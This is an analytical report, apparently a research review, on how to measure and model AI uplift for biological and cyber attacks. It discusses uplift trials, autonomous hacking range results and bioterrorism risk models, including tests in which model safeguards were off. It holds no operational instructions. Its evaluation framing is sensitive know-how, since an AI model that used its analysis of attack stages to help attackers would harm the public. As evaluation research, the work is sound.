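Defenders of Anthropic's approach say that a developer only has to rule out uplift above a stated level, which is much easier than proving that there is none. They are answering the objection that nobody can prove a model safe, so a developer that has to rule out danger will never be able to. Anthropic judged, for example, that Sonnet 4 fell short of the level requiring ASL-3. A developer that can't rule out danger can still release a model with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It described those safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" in a statement that Ho and Berg quote.

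Even a small sample can rule something out if the result is far enough from the threshold. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts questioned the model and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated a rating of 4 from at least a third of them as a sign of the most serious capability. None gave a 4, and the median rating was 2. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance that none of twelve would is under 1%. If the experts chosen were typical, this is good evidence about what experts think of the model, but they can be wrong about how much it would help an attacker.

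The objection has more force as models improve. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of Anthropic's automated tests that those tests could no longer show it to be safe. Anthropic now applies safeguards against a model helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, even before it is confident that the model can provide such help. The open question is whether a model could help a well-resourced team create new weapons far worse than those of the past, which Anthropic calls the CB-2 threshold.

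Expert judgement mostly decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the next version, agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold. It objected that the decision relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that no third party had checked the decision.

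For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic asked teams to work on two scenarios with the model. Of the 16 participants in each, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These opinions about what would have happened without AI can't replace a control group. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is more reassuring. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it above. Until Anthropic answers that, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

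## Meta's 2024 hacking trial and how a null result goes out of date

An uplift trial tests the models available when it is run, and developers replace models every few months. The result stays true of the models tested but becomes a worse guide to what attackers can use. Hacking is the clearest example because AI systems have improved at it so fast. In July 2024, Meta reported that its Llama 3 405B model gave people no significant help in breaking into practice computers. By April 2026, a model from Anthropic could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network by itself.

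### Two hours of hacking

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security. The other 31 were classed as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could already use a Linux terminal.

Each volunteer spent an hour trying to take over a practice computer using only a search engine, then an hour on a different one using the search engine and a version of Llama without moderation. The attack had four phases: scouting the network, finding a weakness, breaking in and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead checked their claims against records of what they typed.

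| Group | Change in phases completed with Llama | Average time saved per phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | +22% (39 against 32) | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| Experts | −6% | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

The time savings are based only on people who reached the same phase in both hours. No novice gained full control of a computer in either hour, so the trial can't give a risk ratio for the whole attack. Even though none of the 31 novices succeeded, the true success rate of such novices with Llama could be as high as 9% (own calculation).

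The p-values come from a log-rank test, which here compares how quickly two groups finished phases. With 71 phases completed, the novices' p-value of 0.34 corresponds to finishing phases about 1.25 times as fast with Llama, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.0. The trial had about 83% power to detect a doubling of speed and 40% to detect a 1.5-fold gain. The result is about 4 times as likely if Llama gave no uplift as if it doubled novices' speed, but slightly more likely under a 1.4-fold gain than under no uplift. (The speed, power and likelihood figures are this report's own calculations, which treat the phases as independent although each novice contributed several.) The null result is therefore moderate evidence against a large benefit to novices, but no evidence against a small one.

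Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with Llama, but people's opinions of it barely correlated with the time they saved. This is another reason to distrust participants' own estimates of what they could have done without a model.

### Why the order matters

Everybody worked without Llama for the first hour and with it for the second. The difference between the two hours therefore combines the effect of the model with the effect of order, and the data can't separate them. Wan and colleagues randomised which computer each person attacked first, which controls for one computer being easier than the other but not for practice.

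The order could have biased the result either way. Volunteers may have used techniques in the second hour that they learned in the first. They may also have been tired or late for a meeting, and one person waited for Llama's long answers to finish so that observers would have the full text. If going second alone raised the number of phases completed by 20%, Llama's contribution to the novices' 1.22 ratio is 1.22/1.2, or about 1.02. If going second lowered the number by 10%, Llama's contribution is 1.22/0.9, or about 1.36. More volunteers would have narrowed the confidence interval without removing this bias.

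The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half the participants start with AI and half start without it. If AI multiplies performance by *u* and going second multiplies it by *s*, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it is *u*/*s* in the first half and *u* × *s* in the second. Multiplying the two ratios gives *u*², which removes the order effect. This works only if the order effect is the same for both halves. People who start with AI may still remember what they learned from it when they work without it an hour later, which would make the model look less useful than it was. Using separate groups with and without AI avoids this problem but requires more people.

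### A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots

RAND ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of the 157 participants could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups attempted three complete attack chains in a test environment.

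The uplift estimates were mostly not significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. An 18-point gain would be large if real. But if about 80 participants were novices, and their completion rate rose from 20% to 38% with AI, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points (own calculation with assumed rates). Safeguards may also have limited the gain, since half of the AI group encountered refusals.

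Two other comparisons found larger differences but are harder to interpret. In a hacking competition described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 73% of 120 teams running AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. That gap is too large to be chance, but the teams chose whether to use AI, and the more capable ones may have chosen it. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) reports a 400% higher completion rate on simulated phishing tasks among 15 novices with AI than among 15 with only the internet. If each person either finished or didn't, that could mean five people finished with AI and one without, which isn't significant (p = 0.08), or fifteen with AI and three without, which is highly significant.

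### The same challenges a few months later

RAND then gave its challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer instead of just giving advice. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts given to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

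The models were publicly available by April 2026, and RAND published the human trial at the end of May. The trial's finding that the harder attacks were out of reach even with AI was therefore already outdated when it was published.

AISI's own tests show a similar change. The Last Ones, one of its test ranges, simulates a corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved. The rise from three to six could easily be luck (p = 0.18, own calculation), but luck could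 not explain the change since 2024, when Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 attack a computer by itself and every attempt to break in failed across 85 runs.

These ranges had no defenders, and the models started with access to the network. AISI later built a hardened range with automated protection. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that by December two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, no people were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

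### Autonomous success and human uplift

None of these later tests measured uplift. An autonomous test measures how often a model succeeds alone. Uplift also depends on how well people do without the model and on what they do with it. A model may save a day's work for an expert who would have succeeded anyway, without changing the success rate. A novice may ignore good advice, as some probably did in the computer-based biology trial. A model that fails alone may still help someone who can correct its mistakes.

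The two quantities are connected, though, because a person can simply hand over the task:

novice's success rate with AI ≥ share of novices who can run the agent × agent's success rate

As a made-up example, if half of all novices could run an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, at least 15% of all novices would succeed. If 1% would have succeeded without AI, the risk ratio is at least 15. This assumes that people let the agent work and that safeguards don't stop it. An agent's frequent success is therefore much stronger evidence of uplift than its failure is evidence against uplift. For Llama in 2024, the minimum success rate was close to zero, so the model's failure on its own was weak evidence about its value as an assistant.

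RAND's trial is still useful for this calculation because it showed that people hardly ever complete the harder challenges without AI. That provides one of the two success rates needed for a risk ratio. Control groups' results also go out of date as search engines and tutorials improve, but probably more slowly than AI groups' results.

### Carrying an old estimate forward

Few old results come with a rerun like RAND's. For the rest, a simple rule is to start from the posterior for the log risk ratio and change two things as time passes. The centre moves up by an assumed yearly drift, because newer models probably help more, and the uncertainty grows, because nobody knows how much more:

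mean after *t* years = starting mean + drift × *t*

variance after *t* years = starting variance + (added standard deviation per year)² × *t*

Take the posterior calculated earlier from the Active Site trial, with a median risk ratio of 1.55 and a standard deviation of 0.27 on the log scale. Assume a drift of 0.2 a year, which is a gain of about 22%, and an added standard deviation of 0.4 a year. (Both rates are invented.) After 18 months:

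1. The mean is 0.438 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.738, which is a median risk ratio of 2.09.
2. The variance is 0.27² + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.313, so the standard deviation is 0.56.
3. A threefold uplift has a logarithm of 1.099, which is 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of exceeding it is 26%.

| Age of the result | Median risk ratio | 95% credible interval | Chance of more than twofold uplift | Chance of more than threefold uplift |
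|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1.55 | 0.9 to 2.6 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 0.8 to 3.7 | 35% | 8% |
| 12 months | 1.9 | 0.7 to 4.9 | 45% | 17% |
| 18 months | 2.1 | 0.7 to 6.3 | 53% | 26% |
| 24 months | 2.3 | 0.7 to 7.9 | 59% | 34% |

The trial nearly ruled out a tripling for the models it tested, but under these assumptions that reassurance was mostly gone within a year and a half (own calculation).

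The added uncertainty matters at least as much as the drift. The chance of a tripling after 18 months would be 12% with the added uncertainty but no drift, and 9% with the drift but no added uncertainty. Someone who doubts that newer models are more helpful on average should therefore still trust an old null result less, unless they are sure that newer models are no more helpful.

The rule assumes gradual change, but the RAND results suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. The harder challenges remained unsolved with chatbots from 2025, but agents then solved all of them. If there were also a 20% chance that such a jump had tripled the risk ratio within the 18 months, the chance of more than threefold uplift would be about 39% instead of 26%. An analyst who knows that a new kind of tool has appeared should look for evidence about that tool instead of relying on the rule.

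### Estimating the drift

The best way to estimate the drift would be to repeat one trial with successive models. Anthropic's trials with biologists come closest to this, with ratios of 1.82, 1.97 and about 1.7 for three models in turn. The ratios show no clear trend, but the groups were so small and the conditions differed so much that the trials can't rule out a drift well above 0.2.

Automated tests provide more data, but they measure task length rather than uplift. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an independent estimate of 5.7 months by the firm Lyptus Research. Doubling every 4.7 months is a gain of 1.77 a year on the log scale, so a drift of 0.2 would mean that about a ninth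 of the growth in task length carries over to uplift. If a quarter carried over, the median in the example would reach 3.0 after 18 months. Nobody has measured that share, and the trend is also uncertain. Lyptus found that one model could handle tasks more than three times as long with five times the computing budget, which is equivalent to about ten months of progress at the estimated rate (own calculation).

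Trends in AI hacking ability are also a poor guide to how well AI can help with laboratory work. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan the joining of DNA, the strongest system tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 30.6%. Most failures came from missing checks that an experienced biologist would make, rather than from gaps in basic knowledge. But Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models were also much better than mid-2025 models at handling badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write.

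Their reanalysis of cloning suggests a rough figure for the effect of roughly a year of progress. If better advice had raised the AI group's successes from 12 to about 25, the log risk ratio for cloning would have risen by 0.73. Averaged over Active Site's five tasks, assuming no improvement on the other four, the rise is about 0.15 (own calculation). The cloning figure is probably too high and the zeros for the other four tasks are probably too low, so 0.2 is a reasonable starting value.

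Experts can also estimate the link directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) asked security experts to convert scores on two benchmarks into changes in the parts of a risk model, with confidence intervals. An analyst could update such estimates when a new model's scores come out, but they would remain judgements until a trial tested them. Forecasts of future trial results could serve the same purpose.

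Drift is harder to estimate from real misuse. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Medium- and high-risk users made up 33% of the cases in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. That increase is consistent with growing uplift, but it would also happen if Anthropic got better at catching skilled attackers or if more skilled attackers began using AI.

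### Repeating the trials

Running a laboratory trial every six months, as Righetti proposes, would replace much of this guesswork with measurement. If Active Site repeated its trial after 18 months with the same precision, the new result should get about three-quarters of the weight in an estimate that combines the two.

How often to repeat a trial depends on how fast the uncertainty grows. Suppose it grows as in the example, and every trial is as precise as Active Site's pooled estimate. In a long series of trials, the estimate just before each new result would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.1 in either direction with a trial every six months, 2.6 with one a year and 3.0 with one every 18 months (own calculation). If each trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, running one every six months would cost about $1.9 million a year more than running one a year. That seems worth paying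 to inform decisions about models used by millions of people, but only if the results come out quickly. With a six-month delay before publication, six-monthly trials would reduce the uncertainty hardly any more than yearly trials published immediately.

METR considers finding capable staff a bigger obstacle than money. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an extra model on people already recruited is straightforward. METR also suggests that a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models came out, might suit a period when people constantly need evidence to make decisions. Including an older model each time would help distinguish the effect of better models from that of better participants.

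No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated Active Site's tasks with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work, and expected that such studies could find greater uplift. Until someone runs such a trial, any estimate of how much the newest models help novices in a laboratory depends heavily on how much uplift is assumed to have changed since Active Site's trial.

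## From laboratory tasks to a complete attack

Even an up-to-date laboratory trial would cover only part of an attack. An attacker also has to make a plan, obtain materials, set up somewhere to work and release the result, which then has to spread if the attack is to cause an epidemic. The attack fails if any of these stages fails, so the yearly risk is roughly a product:

yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(last stage | all earlier stages)

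The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to attackers who have completed the earlier stages. Those attackers are usually more capable than average, so multiplying success rates measured in the general population gives too low an answer, as it would have for Active Site's three core tasks.

### How uplift on one stage changes the total

Suppose that people attempt an attack twice a year and that each of five stages has a 20% chance of success. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the chance of success at a stage by 1.4, which is close to Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task. (Own calculation with invented inputs.)

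| Situation | Yearly risk | Multiple of the risk without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.064% | 1 |
| 1.4 times at one stage | 0.090% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times at all five stages | 0.34% | 5.4 |
| 1.4 times at four stages, while the fifth has a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI doesn't change | 0.00001% | 3.8 |

The number of stages at which AI helps can matter more than how much it helps at any one of them. A trial that found a doubling at one stage would attract more attention than one that found a factor of 1.4, but a factor of 1.4 at every stage would raise the risk much more. In the last row, AI nearly quadruples the risk, but the total is only about one in eight million a year because one stage is almost impossible, which tests of only the other four stages would not reveal.

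These multiplications assume that people who pass a stage only because of AI do as well at later stages as people who would have passed it anyway, which is doubtful. Suppose half of those who would pass the laboratory stage unaided succeed at the next stage, but only a fifth of those who needed AI do. If AI gets 1.4 times as many people through the laboratory stage, it gets only 1.16 times as many through both (own calculation).

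### What Active Site's trial left out or changed

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their trial's conditions differed from an attacker's in many ways, and the differences don't all bias the result in the same direction.

| Difference | In the trial | Likely error in the null result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring materials | Active Site supplied them | Understates uplift if AI helps here | Weak and mixed |
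| Setting up a laboratory | Active Site provided one | Understates uplift if AI helps here | Reasoning only |
| Joining the steps | Separate tasks, some simplified | Unclear | AI users did no better at cloning even in simplified form |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions, no homework | Probably understates uplift | AI users were ahead at nearly every step |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus | Unclear | People attended 37 of 39 sessions on average |
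| Skill | Novices only | Probably understates uplift | Biologists wrote better protocols with Claude |
| Teams | Everyone worked alone | Unclear | RAND's teams of three showed no significant uplift |
| Use of the models | Four hours of training | Probably understates uplift | 40% of AI users had no recorded image uploads |
| Advice from people | No messaging or posting on forums | Probably overstates uplift | Reasoning only |
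| Safeguards | No safety classifiers | Overstates uplift for attackers whose model refuses | Refusals hampered RAND's teams in 2024 |

Leaving out a stage makes everyone's chance of success look too high, but it doesn't necessarily bias the ratio between the groups. The ratio for a whole attack exceeds the trial's only if AI also helps at the missing stages, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, based on interviews with biosecurity researchers, reports that most evaluations cover designing and producing a pathogen, and that the practical side of an attack is less well understood. It also reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably design orders that both got past suppliers' checks and worked. In RAND's 2024 exercise, the largest advantage for a model was in operational feasibility, but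 that could have been chance.

Uplift could be higher or lower for a complete attack than for the separate tasks. Participants in the virus task didn't have to use what they had made in the cloning task, so an unnoticed cloning mistake couldn't ruin their later work. In a real project it could, and bad advice about cloning would then cancel out the model's help with other steps. If the model gave good advice at every step, the gains would multiply.

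More time could also increase or reduce the uplift from AI. With another month, some of the AI users who were ahead might have finished, but so might some of the control group. The uplift would probably increase, because many attackers give up. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. If that is right, AI that saves time would let more attackers succeed before they quit.

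Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience with biology or language models changed how much AI helped people with cell culture. But all the participants were novices, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect of experience. Anthropic's trials with biologists are more relevant to skilled attackers, although they tested only written protocols.

Better use of the models would plausibly have increased uplift, but this is unproven. Over the eight weeks, participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text), and the heaviest users weren't clearly more successful. The effect of motivation and teamwork on uplift is even harder to judge, because both would also help people without AI. A determined attacker might get more out of a chatbot, or might find the same information without one.

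On balance, the trial probably understates what AI could do for a capable attacker without safeguards in the way, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose someone thinks these differences hide uplift by a factor of 1.2, give or take a factor of 1.5. Starting from the median risk ratio of 1.55 calculated earlier from the pooled tasks, their median rises to about 1.9, and the chance of more than threefold uplift rises from 0.7% to about 16%. Widening the range without moving its centre would be enough to raise that chance to about 9%. (Own calculation, treating the factor of 1.5 as one standard deviation.)

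### From capable novices to epidemics

Righetti's model for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, covers every step of one kind of attack, in which up to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation make and release a known virus. Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

The model multiplies a few inputs, separately for three groups of people. The table shows each input's present-day value and, after the arrow, its value in a scenario where AI helps substantially.

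| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

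(The published table describes the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

For graduates today, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people capable of an attack. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, that is about 0.0016 attempts a year. Adding 0.0060 from the PhDs and 0.0005 from everyone else gives 0.0081, or roughly one attempt by a capable attacker every 120 years. Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly probability is 0.16%. With the AI scenario's inputs, it is 1.14% (own calculation). His reported figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he simulated the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges.

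A study could test both of the scenario's conditions. The first is that a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points. The second is that graduates with AI produce attack plans that an expert panel scores at 7 out of 9 on average, using the scale from RAND's exercise, in which teams with a model averaged 3.30.

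Meeting the second condition doesn't change any input, not even the share who overcome the practical obstacles. Righetti assumes that AI's help with these obstacles roughly cancels out against the lower ability of the extra people who get that far. By contrast, he makes several changes that the conditions don't require. He assumes that an AI system this useful would also help PhDs and people without a science degree, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. These assumptions account for much of the increase (own calculation from the inputs in the table):

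| Change, added one at a time | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Present day | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success among graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success among PhDs doubles | 0.59% |
| Laboratory success among everyone else rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Attempts double among everyone except PhDs | 1.14% |

By itself, the 10-point rise that a trial could detect brings the probability to about 0.47%. The doubling of attempts, which no uplift trial can measure, adds nearly as much as all the other changes combined.

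Active Site's trial comes close to testing the laboratory condition. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the AI group, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 points (own calculation). The interval excludes a 10-point rise, but only for mid-2025 models, mostly undergraduate participants and eight weeks of work on somewhat simpler tasks. If AI instead multiplied laboratory success by 1.4 for both groups without PhDs and changed nothing else, the risk model's yearly probability would rise only from 0.16% to 0.18% (own calculation).

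### How uncertain the model is, and its two headlines

Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates after reading a draft. Six were experts in biosecurity or related fields, and five were "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record.

| | Present day (90% range) | AI scenario (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| All eleven reviewers, medians | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
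| The six experts, medians | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

The reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning, so the similar medians are not independent confirmation. For some inputs, two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The number of attempts is especially uncertain, and Righetti's range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million. He also gives different figures for the share of people without PhDs who would overcome the practical obstacles, with 26% or 33% in his tables and 50% in his text. Using 50%, the same calculation gives 0.20% for the present day and 1.96% for the AI scenario (own calculation).

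His headline figures are medians, which are lower than the mean when a distribution has a long upper tail. If his ranges are roughly lognormal, the mean probability is about 0.35% today and 2.6% in the AI scenario (own calculation). Someone weighing the cost of safeguards against expected harm should use the means.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* has two versions of its headline estimate. The abstract says the yearly probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. The web page summary says Righetti found a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. In the full report, the first pair of percentages is Righetti's and the second is his reviewers' medians. But the reviewers' estimates imply only about 6,000 extra deaths, so the web page may instead contain Righetti's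 figures from an earlier draft. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the risk rises six- or sevenfold in both versions and the difference between them is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either.

### Baseline risk and AI-added risk

The present-day figure and the increase are different quantities, and evidence about uplift applies only to the increase. If *B* is the yearly risk without AI and *U* is the factor by which AI multiplies it across all the stages and the number of attempts, then

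total risk = *B* × *U* = *B* + *B* × (*U* − 1)

*B* is the baseline risk, and *B* × (*U* − 1) is the AI-added risk. A null result can bring an estimate of *U* closer to 1, which shrinks the estimated AI-added risk towards zero. It doesn't change *B*, so the total risk can't fall below the baseline unless AI makes attackers less effective.

Righetti's headline estimate puts the baseline risk at 0.15% and has AI adding 0.85 percentage points if the scenario comes true. Someone who gives the scenario a 20% chance should put the total risk at 0.15% + 0.2 × 0.85%, or 0.32%. A null result lowers that total to 0.27% if the trial had 36% power to detect uplift of that size, and to 0.17% if it had 90% power (own calculation).

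Even when a study finds no difference between its groups, the control group's results can change an estimate of the baseline. Active Site found that 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks without AI. Someone who had thought almost no novice could do so should raise their baseline, while someone who had expected the forecasters' median of 12% should lower it.

The baseline also appears in the formula for AI-added risk, so a measure that makes any stage harder reduces both the baseline risk and the AI-added risk. For example, halving the chance that attackers can obtain materials would cut the total risk in the AI scenario from 1.0% to 0.5%. David Manheim, a researcher Transformer interviewed, says that the vast majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

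### Experts or novices

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. Skilled people know what to ask a model, can recognise a wrong answer, and may need help with only one or two problems. If a new model helps skilled attackers before it helps novices, those attackers may have had dangerous help for months or years by the time a trial with novices detects uplift. The concern has some historical support, since the suspect in the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, was an anthrax researcher.

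The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti counts over 130 science and technology graduates for every biology PhD, and even a small chance of success per person adds up across so many people. Skilled people also rarely want to kill. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

Righetti's inputs show how both sides could be right. PhDs account for about 74% of the baseline risk in his model, and doubling their laboratory success would add nearly three times as much risk as doubling everyone else's. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about 21%. Experts can gain only so much, because a 20% success rate can't rise more than fivefold, while a 1% rate has much more room. However, the PhDs' large share today depends on the assumption that they are ten times as likely to attempt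 an attack as equally capable graduates. If the two groups were equally likely to try, PhDs would account for about 22% of the baseline risk. (All own calculations.)

There is less evidence that experts benefit *first* than that they matter. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but only the experts had a model without refusals. In RAND's hacking trial with 2025 chatbots, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack, though neither gain was clearly significant. Finding out would require testing both groups with the same models. Because experts differ so much from one another, the trial would need many of them or a crossover design.

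Part of the disagreement is about why biological attacks are so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes this mostly to technical difficulty and argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. On that view, uplift for novices is the greatest danger. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use a biological weapon. If lack of motive is the main constraint, making more people capable would add less risk. An uplift trial can't settle this because its participants have no motive to attack.

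### Why the number of stages matters

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a simple chain model to ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater risk. An actor in the model must complete a series of independent steps, and the chance of completing each one rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are common and very powerful ones are rare.

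According to *Who Should We Fear More*, if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps in an attack falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do.

In a simplified model, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step of an attack, and 10 powerful actors each have an 80% chance. If the attack has five steps, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.1 for the weak actors and 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3 for the powerful ones, who therefore account for 97% of the total. If it has three steps, the expected numbers are 10 and 5.1, and the weak actors account for two-thirds (own calculation). AI could therefore shift the larger share of the risk from powerful actors to weak ones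 by making a few steps trivial, even if it helped little with the rest.

Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that attention to lone attackers with a virus has left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He accepts that his model omits other threats and suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

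Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that only well-resourced groups could cause a global catastrophe with a new agent, because it is so hard to establish that the agent would spread outside a laboratory. He estimates that this stage is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and thinks AI can't help much because the real-world data is lacking. His estimate is based on theory, not measurement, and it applies less well to known agents, whose ability to spread is already established. He also describes Sandberg and Nelson as having found that weak actors pose most of the danger, but in their model that happens only when there are few steps.

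If Montague's reasoning applied to the attacks in Righetti's model, it would matter more than any uplift trial so far. Replacing the 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic with 1 in 100,000 would cut the yearly probability in the AI scenario from 1.0% to about one in two million (own calculation). Righetti's interviewees disagreed about how likely a known virus is to cause an epidemic, and he based the 20% largely on private conversations with experts.

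## How forecasters revised their risk estimates after the Active Site result

Risk models like Righetti's rely heavily on expert judgement, so it matters how experts change their minds after seeing a trial's results. Researchers seem to have recorded this only once. Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects and scores predictions, asked 77 people to forecast the results of Active Site's trial before they were known, along with the risk of a large disease outbreak in 2028. They repeated the survey three months later, after the respondents had learned the results. The median risk forecast had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%.

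### Forecasts of the trial

In the first survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. (The last column is own calculation.)

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, median | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
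| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most respondents overestimated how often the novices would succeed, with or without AI, although the control group's true success rate could have been the 12% that the median respondent predicted.

Parry and colleagues conclude that virologists did worst. That is true of the success rates, but the ratio between the virologists' two medians was the closest of the three to the observed ratio, and it almost equals the pooled model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They thought the tasks were far easier than they were, and expected AI to make comparatively little difference. (A ratio of medians isn't the same as the median respondent's own ratio, so this is only a rough comparison.)

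None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, though the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of resampled data sets. The groups also predicted only one trial, and its tasks turned out to be hard, which favoured any group that tended to give low numbers. On easier tasks, the ranking might have been reversed. FRI warns against drawing a firm conclusion about forecasters and experts from this result.

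Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. A forecaster who knew this could have lowered their prediction for the AI group before seeing any data.

### From 0.3% to 0.2%

Forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

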